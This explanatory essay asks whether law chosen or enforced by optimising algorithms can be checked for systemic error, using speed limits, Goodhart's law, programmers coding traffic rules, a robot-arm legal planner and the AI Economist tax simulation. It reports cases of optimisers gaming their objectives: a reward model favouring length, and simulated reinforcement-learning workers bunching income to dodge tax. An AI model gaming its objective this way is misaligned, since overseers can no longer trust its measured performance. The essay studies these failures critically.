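# Whether law made and enforced by optimising algorithms can be checked for systemic error

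## How a legal rule becomes something an algorithm optimises

Algorithmic lawmaking is the use of computer programs to choose, draft or enforce legal rules. Tax authorities use these programs to decide whose returns to examine, and welfare agencies use them to look for fraud and overpayment. Courts consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant, and researchers have begun using them to design whole tax schedules. Many of these programs optimise, meaning that they search possible rules or decisions for the ones that score best on a formula, called the program's objective.

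Officials and researchers often judge the whole system by one figure, such as debt recovered or accidents avoided. That figure can improve while the law fails to do what its makers wanted. Whether anyone can detect this failure depends a good deal on how people turned the law into a formula. Legal scholars usually use the speed limit as an example.

### The micro-directive

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. Every driver knows in advance what it requires, but it requires the same thing in fog as on a dry, empty road. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. It fits any situation, but a driver may not learn what it meant until a judge decides the case.

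In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, law professors at Chicago and Toronto, proposed a kind of law called the micro-directive, which would have the merits of both rules and standards. The legislature would enact only a goal. Machines would translate the goal into a very large catalogue of simple commands, one for every situation, and send each citizen facing a choice the command that applies. A driver, for example, would see a speed limit on the dashboard. In their work on contracts, Casey and Niblett compare this to a self-driving car, whose passenger relies on the car to choose direction, speed and lane.

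*A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (Casey and Niblett, 2019) treats a yield sign as a standard, a stop sign as a clumsy rule, and a traffic light with sensors as an early micro-directive. The light's full instructions would be unreadable because they depend on traffic, weather and the time of day, but the driver only needs to see red or green.

Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, shows how quickly speed limits multiply when they depend on circumstances. Limits that vary with the hour of the day, three grades of weather, five types of road and three grades of driver history would number 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080, far more than any legislature would write by hand. In Robinson's account, the limits would also adjust automatically to meet a goal such as keeping road deaths below a certain number. They would rise as cars become safer over the years and fall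 when the risk suddenly increases.

Casey and Niblett argue that even an imperfect algorithm should be preferred if it does better than both a judge and a blunt rule. The 55 mph limit produces thousands of errors a day, and nobody counts them. Judges who apply a standard can be inconsistent, and they know the outcome, which affects their view of what was reasonable. A micro-directive reaches citizens before they act, and a government that has committed itself to one cannot rewrite the law afterwards to punish people it dislikes. Some scholars reject the comparison, including Endicott and Yeung (2021), who argue that unrestrained personalisation by computer is incompatible with the rule of law. Anyone who accepts the comparison needs to define "better".

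### An error needs an objective

Casey and Niblett acknowledge that lawmakers who use an algorithm must first specify what a law is meant to achieve. A speed limit can serve several ends, such as fewer accidents, quicker journeys and less pollution. A legislature that sets the limit at 55 does not have to say which of these it wants, or how much of one it would give up for another. It may not even have a view. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm that minimised only accidents would set the limit at zero. To get any other answer, the lawmaker has to assign weights to travel time, crash risk, fuel use and pollution before the program runs.

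Their definition of error follows from this. An error is an application of the law that fails to achieve the law's objective, so nobody can know whether an error has occurred without knowing the objective. Given the same data on a particular driver, letting them do 60 in light rain might be an error if the law aims only to reduce road deaths, but might not be if it also gives weight to an hour saved on the way to work.

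The word "objective" can mean either the formula in the program or what the law is for, and the difference affects every part of checking for error. Casey and Niblett recognise the difference, since they discuss human intervention on the assumption that the algorithm's objectives and the law's are perfectly aligned. A zero limit scores perfectly on the formula, so it is not an error in the first sense. A critic who calls it absurd has to appeal to a purpose that the formula left out. From here on, "objective" means the formula and "purpose" means what the law is meant to achieve, as its makers or the public would put it.

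Lawmakers may not be able to supply the formula. Ben-Shahar (2026), in *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands*, examines whether they can quantify a rule's objectives in advance, and whether they should want to. Cox (2026) disputes the claim that machines would decide better than judges, because building such a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which is hard while people remain unsure which values should govern. Casey and Niblett themselves expect the main obstacle to be disagreement about what law is for, rather than a shortage of data.

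Where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective but are broadly content with the courts, an algorithm could learn to predict what past judges would have decided, for instance on whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The program would still have an objective, which is to agree with past judgments, but meeting it would not show that those judgments were good.

### From purpose to decision

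Turning a law's purpose into a command on a dashboard takes several steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. The target is the outcome that would show the law had met its purpose, whether or not anyone records it. The metric is the quantity people record. A search then finds the rule that scores best on a formula built from the metrics, a programmer writes the rule as code, and the code produces decisions about people.

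| Stage | For a speed limit | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People should travel quickly and safely | Lawmakers disagree about it, or forget something the public cares about, such as exhaust fumes |
| Target | Few deaths and injuries, short journeys | Injuries count, but the fear that keeps children from crossing the road does not |
| Metric | Crashes in police records, journey times from road sensors | Police never hear of some crashes, so a dangerous road looks safe |
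| Rule | The 1,080 limits that score best on the formula | The weights are wrong, or the limits suit one lucky year |
| Code | The program that looks up the limit | A missing weather reading counts as good weather |
| Decision | "50" on one driver's dashboard, or a fine | A camera misreads a number plate and a stranger gets the fine |

An engineer can look for the errors in the bottom two rows without any opinion about what roads are for. The written rule gives one answer, the program gives another, and someone has to fix the program. (Even this is less tidy than it sounds: programmers who set out to encode the same speed limit have written versions that differ.)

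That method stops working higher up the table. If the code applies all 1,080 limits correctly, and those limits are the best available under the formula, every internal test passes, whatever is wrong with the police records. To find errors in the records, somebody has to look outside the system, for example by comparing police reports with hospital admissions. Comparing records cannot show whether the target is wrong, because that is a dispute about what the law should achieve.

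Metrics often stand in for targets that cannot be measured directly, and a metric used this way is called a proxy. Some gap between a proxy and its target is normal, but when the gap is so large that improving the proxy does not improve the target, there is a proxy-target mismatch. Robinson sets this problem aside by assuming that the algorithm is accurate, leaving the choice of goal to the lawmaker and supposing that drivers cannot trick the model. This is reasonable in an article about freedom and the rule of law, but it means that the efficiency he grants to algorithmic law depends on someone else having already dealt with the errors that are hardest to find.

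Casey and Niblett's proposal for oversight fits the table fairly well. They would rather see the human choices than the machine's reasoning, and they think demanding transparency about that reasoning is a distraction. They want to know what objective people gave the program and how they arrived at it, how they selected the data, how they programmed it, and how it has performed. The last item is the delicate one because a record of performance is itself a metric.

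### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Systemic errors recur in the same direction across many cases because of the rule, the objective, the data or the code, so they do not cancel out as scattered errors do.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 drivers each have a speed limit that is right for them, and somebody knows these limits independently of any program. Program A sets each limit 5 mph too high or too low, with equal chance. Its average error over the 10,000 drivers has a standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05 mph, so it will almost certainly be within 0.2 mph of zero. Program B has the same scatter but also adds 2 mph to every limit, because its crash records omit injuries that were never reported to the police. Its limits are therefore 7 mph too high or 3 mph too low, and they would average about 2 mph too high even with a million drivers.

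Program A can harm drivers, for example by setting a limit 5 mph too high, but individual appeals can correct this kind of error. Under program B, a driver whose limit is 7 mph too high has little reason to suspect anything except bad luck. Someone who checked 100 drivers at random would be much more likely to detect the program's 2 mph bias, because the average of 100 misses has a standard error of about 0.5 mph, which puts the bias four standard errors from zero.

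This works only if the checker gets the right limits from another source. Limits derived from the same police records would omit the same injuries, so the comparison would not show the 2 mph error. An average for the whole system can also hide a systemic error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a program sets limits 3 mph too high on rural roads and 3 mph too low in towns, and half the drivers use each, the average error is zero even though the limit is too high for every rural driver.

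Casey and Niblett expect that predicting past judges' decisions would reduce the influence of outlier judges, but they concede that it would copy any systematic bias in the existing case law. It would therefore remove the kind of error that program A makes and keep the kind that program B adds. The output would be more consistent, which is easy to mistake for more accurate. Casey and Niblett also warn that the law stops developing if courts see fewer new cases.

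### Goodhart's law

An algorithm that optimises a metric with a fixed fault inherits that fault, but optimising can also make the fault worse. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people adopt it as their goal.

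*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four things that can produce that result. The distinction is useful because a check that catches one may miss another.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law comes from selection alone. Picking the cases with the highest scores selects partly for merit and partly for the difference between score and merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

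In the extremal form, the search reaches conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the model was only an approximation that worked over the observed range, or because the system itself behaves differently under the new conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can withstand, so that high readings no longer match the damage in the usual way. The zero speed limit can be read as an extremal case, because fewer accidents usually mean a better-run road, but that connection fails when nobody is moving.

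Causal failures arise because the regulator's own action changes the system. For example, someone might use a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. A correlation can also mislead because a third factor causes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a scoring model for written answers that might come to favour length because longer answers tend to be more informative. Selecting for length then yields long answers that are no better. Similarly, suppose engineers set high speed limits on wide, straight roads, and those roads have few crashes. An algorithm that treated the high limits as the cause of the safety would raise limits everywhere to make people safer.

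Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, describes what looks like a legal counterpart to the windmills. He argues that giving every driver on a motorway a personal speed limit would make the motorway less safe, because nobody could tell whether the car behind was speeding or within its own limit. Traffic would be worse even though each limit might suit its driver. Hellgardt has no measurements to support this argument. A defender of micro-directives could answer that an algorithm scored on crashes across the whole motorway would detect the damage and bring the limits closer together. It eventually would, but it would have to learn this from crashes under the new law, because records from a road with one shared limit don't show what happens when drivers have different limits.

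The adversarial form occurs only when other people have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. If driver history affects the speed limit, a driver with a bad record can register the car to a relative with a good one, which lowers the recorded risk without changing how the car is driven. Casey and Niblett foresee that citizens will alter their personal characteristics to get a better deal. They propose, chiefly for tax, that the government fix the law in advance and reveal its content only after the citizen has acted. This would suit speed limits poorly, because drivers need to know the limit to obey it.

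### The best of 1,000 rules

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form by treating a metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise. For a numerical example, suppose each candidate rule has a true value V, meaning how well it would serve the purpose, and a score S = V + N, where N is noise. V and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An algorithm scores 1,000 such rules and keeps the one with the highest score.

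Each rule's score is the sum of its true value, V, and an error, N, which both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and N contribute equally on average, so the winning rule's true value averages about 2.3.

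The search still found a better rule than a random pick, which has an average true value of 0. But the score of 4.6 overstates the rule's value, since even a perfect metric would have found only 3.24. Searching more rules raises both the score and the true value of the top-scoring rule, and widens the gap between them. The top scorer of 10 rules scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1, while the top scorer of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

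*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Here the correction is to halve every score, which removes the exaggeration from the forecast but leaves the ranking, and so the choice of rule, unchanged. It also requires knowing how large the noise is, which can't be worked out from the scores alone. Another remedy is to measure the winning rule again. If the error was luck, such as a quiet winter on the roads, the second score will average about 2.3, showing that the first was too high. But if the error is a lasting feature of how the metric treats that rule, for example because its limits push crashes onto roads where nobody reports them, a second measurement in the same records will give 4.6 again.

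The figures depend on assumptions that real rules may not meet. The 1,000 rules must be independent draws from the same distribution, although in practice many candidates are slight variations on each other. The noise must average zero and be as large as the real differences between rules. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the winning rule scores about 7.2 but its true value is about 1.4. The figures also apply only if nobody reacts to the choice of rule, so they don't cover the causal and adversarial forms.

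The normal distribution matters too, because it makes huge errors very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme discrepancies between goal and measure occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long tails, meaning more frequent extreme discrepancies, make both more likely, because when a few rules have enormous errors in their scores, the top-scoring rule is usually one of them.

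Law may violate the assumption that noise is independent of true value more often than any other. A limit can score well because it causes harm that nobody measures, and noise and true value are then negatively correlated. If the distributions are still normal but the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with true value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 rules scores about 8.6 on average. Its true value averages about −0.6, which is worse than the average for a rule chosen at random.

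## What happened when programmers turned a speed limit into code

Writing a program to enforce a speed limit of 55 miles per hour seems easy, since a car is either going faster than 55 or it isn't. In 2013 Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti of the US military academy at West Point, with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, tested that assumption. In the experiment described in their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, 52 programmers working separately each wrote software to read one car's speed data and issue mock tickets.

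The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point who had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each received the speeds a Toyota Prius had recorded on an hour-long commute and a file of speed limits the researchers had compiled by hand. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They wrote a detailed specification for other programmers, had a computer scientist and a lawyer check it for accuracy, and gave some of those programmers a spoken briefing as well.

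*Strict-ish liability?*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, even though the car's speed was not in dispute. Programs by students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), the same four researchers say the experiment showed that a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. Police posted at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none.

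### One minute of driving

Much of the spread came from how programmers counted offences. A sensor in the car takes readings continuously, so the programmer has to decide whether each reading over the limit is a separate offence or whether consecutive ones count as a single offence. A traffic officer rarely has to decide this, because a speed gun measures a car once as it passes.

Suppose the law simply bans driving faster than 55 mph, and a sensor records a car's speed once a second. In one minute the car does 54 mph for 8 seconds, 57 for 12, 55 for 4, 58 for 16, 54 for 6, 63 for 10 and 54 for the last 4. That makes 38 readings above the limit, in three separate stretches. Police officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 mph, according to Ars Technica, so a programmer might build in a tolerance.

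| What counts as one offence | No tolerance | 5 mph tolerance | 10 mph tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading over the limit | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Each unbroken stretch over the limit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Each journey with any speeding | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A programmer could use the text of the law to defend any row of the table. In the first row, oddly, the number of offences depends on the equipment. A sensor that took ten readings a second would record 380 offences in the same minute, so a city could buy faster sensors and multiply its fines by ten.

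Sensor error affects the rows differently. If the sensor misreads a single second in the middle of the 58 mph stretch as 55, the count of readings falls from 38 to 37, but the stretch splits in two, so the count of stretches rises from three to four and the driver gets an extra ticket. A programmer could prevent this by ignoring gaps shorter than, say, three seconds, but the law has no rule about gaps either.

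Tolerance is harder because it has more than one justification. On hilly stretches, the car in the experiment exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine someone who was trying to obey. Practical Ethics also raises the possibility that lawmakers pass strict rules expecting, or even hoping, that police won't catch every violation. If so, a program that enforces the text exactly makes the law harsher than they intended. Lawmakers could write the tolerance into the law, but drivers might then treat 60 as the new limit.

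According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the exception said yes only if she could write in a back door for herself.

The experiment probably exaggerates the spread, because the programmers were students with no legal training and a real traffic department would presumably have told them how to count violations. But a speed limit is one of the simplest kinds of law. A city would also install only one program, so nobody would see how differently another programmer might have written it. If lawmakers meant one ticket per stretch, a program that counts every reading makes a systemic error, because it overcharges almost every speeding driver.

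Checking individual tickets would not expose the problem. Each of the 38 tickets is accurate, since the car was doing 57, 58 or 63 in a 55 zone at that second. The researchers recommend keeping a human reviewer wherever a government automates the analysis of violations, but the reviewer would need to see all of a driver's tickets together to notice anything strange.

An easier check is to repeat the experiment by having several people code the same rule separately and comparing their programs. If the programs give different results, the rule's wording is probably open to interpretation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because programmers with the same training may share a mistaken assumption.

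### What a specification can settle

The researchers' own remedy was a written specification and rigorous testing. Suppose the city chooses the middle row of the table and specifies one ticket for each unbroken stretch of readings above 55, with no tolerance. A programmer then types "at or above 55" by mistake. In the example minute, the four seconds at exactly 55 now join the stretches on either side, and the program issues two tickets where the specification requires three. Running the program on that minute would reveal the mistake. (The mistaken program is stricter than the specification and still issues fewer tickets, so the city's total of fines would be a poor guide to this bug.)

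Tests find mistakes only in the cases that somebody thinks to try. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which is one reason computer scientists have designed languages for writing law as code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) discusses M++, a language for the French tax code that is suited to proofs of correctness. The designers of M++ also wanted the code to follow the tax law clause by clause, not just produce the same tax bill. This may matter as much as the proofs, since it should let a tax lawyer compare a clause with its code and object if they differ.

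Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* describes a programming language for legal text that is so prescriptive it works like an algorithm. "Provably correct" means that the program can be proved to match a formal specification of what it should do, which somebody still has to choose. If the city had specified one ticket per reading, a program that issued 38 tickets in a minute would be provably correct too. A specification can also depart from the statute, as the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme did, and code that matches it will then enforce a rule that the legislature never made.

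Even tax law needs interpreting, though it is the usual example of law that suits being turned into code because officials have little room to reach different answers. The legal scholar Harry Surden, who moderated the session where Conti and Hartzog presented their experiment, pointed out that the tax preparation program TurboTax involves many judgments and design decisions, and that the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

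Involving lawyers is an obvious way to get a better specification. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells laypeople how the law applies to their circumstances. Nine teams had only computer scientists, working alone or in pairs, while the other six each paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work, including screens, conversations and successive versions of the code.

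Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not recognise these errors. This is worse than the West Point result, where the programmers at least disliked what they had built. The difference may be that most people know roughly how many speeding tickets an hour's drive deserves, but few have a similar sense of bankruptcy law.

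Six mixed teams of students are too few to estimate how often real projects fail, and experienced lawyers might have done better. Still, Escher and colleagues point out that much legal software is also produced on short deadlines by people trained in law or programming but not both. They cite Colorado's benefits system, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law or its supporting materials. Someone comparing that question with the statute would have caught the error, but someone testing the software against a specification that already contained the word would not.

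### One robot, four scores

Even after a rule is written in formal logic, something has to supply the facts it applies to, and somebody has to decide what obeying it means in physical terms. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong in both steps.

Researchers simulated a robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite square, with the centre square off limits. They wrote the rules in a logic that handles exceptions and duties that arise after a violation. For example, moving the cube to a checkpoint can earn permission to cross the centre, and a cube that is in the centre illegally must be moved out. The software that plans the pushes works from camera images and the arm's sensors, without access to the cube's true position. It uses a learned model to predict where each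 possible push would leave the cube.

Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the planner, or "agents", over 400 runs each. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards any push that the model predicts would end in an illegal position. The "deviant" agent treats a violation as a penalty that enough progress towards the goal can outweigh. The researchers' main measure counts a run as lawful only if no part of the cube enters an illegal square. By that measure, 64.7% of the social agent's runs were lawful, nearly six times the realistic agent's rate.

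They then scored the same runs on only the rule against entering the centre square, interpreting it in four ways. "Entering" could refer to any part of the cube or only to its midpoint, and the rule could apply to the whole path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest between pushes.

| Agent | Any part, whole path | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, at rest | Midpoint, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
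| Social | 65.5% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Deviant | 44.8% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| Realistic | 11.3% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 35.2% |

The social agent's score varies by 32.3 percentage points depending on the measure, although the cube behaved the same way each time. Under the strictest measure, the agent broke the rule in about 138 of the 400 runs, and under the most lenient, in about nine. All four measures rank the agents in the same order, so any one of them is enough to tell which agent is more law-abiding. But comparing scores from different measures can be misleading. A company selling the deviant agent could advertise its score on the most lenient measure, 68.0%, and appear to beat a competitor that reported the social agent's score on the strictest, 65.5%.

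Waldner and colleagues admit that their choice of measure was an ad hoc engineering judgment. They propose that each rule should come with the measure its drafters had in mind. This would make the choice visible, but they say they discovered how many measures were possible only by building the simulation and trying to enforce the rule. A legislator drafting the rule without a simulation would have had no reason to think about the corners of a cube.

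Errors in the cube's predicted position caused a separate problem. The prediction was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, on squares 13.3 centimetres wide, and for about one push in a hundred it was off by 19 centimetres or more. The duty to leave the centre square took effect 129 times for the social agent. In 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, and the agent had to remedy a violation that existed only in the prediction. None of the scores in the table accounts for these false violations.

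When the researchers gave the planner the cube's true position, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs, so most of the earlier failures had come from perception and not from the legal reasoning. Without the true position, making the planner treat the cube as if it extended 4 centimetres further raised the social agent's compliance rate from 64.7% to 88.7%. This margin helps the robot avoid breaking the rule when its reading is faulty, whereas a police officer's tolerance protects drivers from being penalised because of a faulty reading.

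The researchers could separate these causes because the system logged every decision with the rule and supposed facts behind it, and the simulator held the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system. On a real road, someone would have to get the ground truth from another source. Shay and colleagues gave the example of a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. Its log would show no violation, because the right rule had been correctly applied to a false record.

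## The AI Economist and tax rates chosen in simulation

The robot arm had to obey rules written by people, but the AI Economist, developed by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard, searches for the rules. It tries income tax rates on a small simulated economy, records how the simulated workers respond, and adjusts the rates to raise the economy's score on a formula for social welfare.

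Tax suits this method because a tax schedule is a list of numbers. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with seven income brackets, in which the program can set each bracket's rate from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. That makes 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules. A real government could try very few of them, and experimenting on taxpayers raises ethical questions.

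### How the planner learns

In the smallest version, four workers live on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They gather wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses, which earn between 10 and 30 coins each depending on the builder's skill. A tax year lasts 100 time steps and a run lasts ten years. A program called the planner sets the tax rates and can change them at the start of each year. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on each worker's income but not on their skill.

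Each worker learns to maximise its own utility, which is the value of its money after tax, less the effort of earning it:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins, L is its total effort, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η were 0.5, a worker's first 100 coins would add 20 units of utility, but the next 100 would add only about 8. If earning those next 100 took 6 units of effort, an untaxed worker would do it, but a worker who lost half of them to tax would gain only about 4.5 units and would stop. Taxes therefore discourage work in the simulation without anyone having programmed that effect directly.

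The workers and the planner are both neural networks that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable because each change in tax rates alters which work is worth doing, and the workers' response alters which rates are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore stagger the training. The workers first practise for 50 million steps without taxes, and the penalty for effort is introduced gradually because unskilled workers facing the full penalty would learn to do nothing. The maximum tax rate then starts low and rises slowly. At this stage the planner sets rates almost at random, so that the workers learn to respond to many different tax schedules.

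The planner begins to favour rates that raise welfare only after roughly 30 million more steps. The planner and the workers then keep adapting to each other until the second phase reaches a billion steps. When the researchers let the planner start too early, it failed to improve, partly because it was learning from workers who had not yet learned to respond to a tax.

### Two economies with the same score

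Zheng and colleagues used two formulas for social welfare and trained separate planners on each. The formula they call utilitarian adds up the workers' utilities, giving each worker a weight proportional to 1/C, so that the poor count for more:

welfare = Σ ωᵢuᵢ, where ωᵢ is proportional to 1/Cᵢ and the weights sum to 1

The other formula multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled so that 1 means everyone has the same and 0 means one worker owns everything:

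welfare = (1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)) × ΣCᵢ, where N is the number of workers

Very different economies can get the same score on this formula. Here are two hypothetical ones with four workers each:

| | Coins held by each worker | Productivity | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 1.0 | 400 |
| Economy B | 40, 120, 240, 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |

Economy B is twice as rich, but its poorest worker has less than half as much as anyone in economy A. People disagree about which is better, and a planner trained on this formula would rank them equally. The utilitarian formula can give them different scores if η is set so that the money term becomes a logarithm. Ignoring effort, economy A then scores about 4.6 and economy B about 4.2.

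Expanding the product shows that, with four workers, the score equals twice the poorest worker's coins, plus 4/3 of the second poorest's, plus 2/3 of the third's, plus nothing for the richest. An economy in which three workers have 100 coins and the fourth has 1,000 would score 400, the same as one in which all four have 100. With any number of workers, the richest worker's coins affect the score only when tax or trade moves them to somebody else. This is hard to see from the phrase "equality times productivity", which sounds like an even compromise.

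The product also leaves out effort. If everyone in economy A had to work twice as hard for the same 100 coins, the score would still be 400. Workers limit this themselves by stopping when the coins are no longer worth the effort, but sparing them effort does not in itself raise the planner's score.

### A known answer, and a choice of opponent

Zheng and colleagues first checked the search by running it on a problem with a known solution. The problem was a simpler economy in which 100 workers each decide once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula in 2001 for the best tax rates under these conditions. The planner's tax schedule closely matched the one from Saez's formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

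This is a proper comparison with ground truth, and it would have exposed a bug in the tax calculation or a planner that got stuck on poor rates. It does not test the welfare formula, which both methods were designed to maximise, or whether real people behave like the simulated workers.

The Saez formula also served as the main opponent in the larger economy with trading and houses, where nobody knows the best schedule. For each level of income it gives

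rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average weight that the welfare formula gives to people earning more than that income. The number a is the ratio of the income earned at that level to the number of people above it. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin. Researchers can calculate G and a from the distribution of incomes, but they have to estimate e, and the tax rate depends heavily on it. With G at 0.4 and a at 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

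Those two elasticities come from the experiment. Zheng and colleagues estimated 0.87 with a standard regression of the workers' total income on the tax rate. They then ran the simulation under Saez taxes with many assumed elasticities and found that welfare was highest at about 3. They used this value in the Saez formula when they compared the formula with the planner. The earlier preprint by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), also titled *The AI Economist*, had used an elasticity from regression.

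| Version | Workers | Welfare formula | Elasticity given to Saez | Planner's gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | From regression | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | Equality × productivity | Best found by search | 12% |
| 2022 | 10 | Equality × productivity | Best found by search | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 4 | Utilitarian | Best found by search | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | Utilitarian | Best found by search | 2% |

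The stronger opponent may explain part of the fall from 16% to 12%, but the researchers also changed the simulation in other ways. The table's figures all come from maps with four connected quadrants. On four other maps, where water cut some workers off from the wood, the planner again had the highest average welfare. On one of those maps, however, its lead over the US federal schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

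Zheng and colleagues have a good explanation for why the Saez formula falls short. The formula assumes that one worker's response to tax doesn't affect another's income. In the simulation, raising the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who always earned far less than that. The most skilled worker built less and so bought less wood and stone from them. The planner could learn this effect from experience, but the regression didn't capture it.

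It is less clear how much this matters in a large economy. A single builder can move the price of wood in an economy of four workers, but not in one of millions. Under both formulas, the gain over Saez was smaller with ten workers, as we would expect if the effect fades as the market grows. But two sizes of economy are too few to establish a trend, and groups of high earners in a real economy can affect other people's wages.

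With four workers, the planner chose an odd-looking schedule that taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins at the highest rates and the brackets on either side at much lower ones. Repeated runs on the same map produced similar schedules, so the pattern was not an accident of one run. But the schedules differed a lot between maps, and on the divided maps they depended on which workers had access to the wood. The researchers say that no intuitive explanation of the rates is possible, and they take the differences between maps as evidence that the method adapts well. Those differences also make it risky to apply a schedule from any simulated map to a real country.

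### Workers who game the schedule

High earners among the simulated workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, because the workers could not hide income.

A simplified schedule shows how workers can save tax by bunching their income into one year. Suppose there is no tax on the first 40 coins, 60% on income between 40 and 160, and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 72 a year, or 144 altogether. A worker who earns 300 in one year and 20 in the other has the same total income but pays only 100. If the 60% and 20% rates were swapped, so that rates rose with income, bunching would cost 60 coins more in tax than earning steadily. In the experiments the workers gamed both the planner's schedule and the Saez schedule, which had falling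 rates, but not the US schedule.

This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The simulation revealed a loophole that nobody had anticipated, before any taxpayer could use it. It also showed that the planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected the most overall. An analysis on paper that assumed steady incomes would have missed both the loophole and its effect on revenue.

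The workers can only find loopholes that the programmers made possible. At each step they choose from 50 actions: four moves, 44 kinds of trading offer, building a house, or doing nothing. They cannot move abroad, take wages as shares, pay a relative or conceal a sale, so the simulation needs nothing like a tax audit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts that the planner finds schedules that the Saez analysis does not, but adds that the planner's ranking depends on the welfare formula and on workers having no responses outside the modelled actions. The formula certainly affects how the other schedules rank, since Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on the utilitarian formula but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

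### What happened with human players

For the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues also paid people to play the game. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each person played four five-minute rounds under different tax systems and earned a bonus in proportion to utility, for an average of about $20 an hour.

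The game people played differed from the one the planner had trained on. The researchers removed trading because they could not make an interface that people found usable. In the new version, only building required effort. People also earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided every bracket's income limits by three. They used one fixed tax schedule from the simulations instead of a planner that changed the rates every year.

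The planner's schedule now did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, the measure on which the planner had led by 16% in simulation. It beat having no tax by a statistically significant margin. In a second batch of games, the researchers used a welfare measure weighted towards the poor, and the planner's schedule did significantly better than every alternative.

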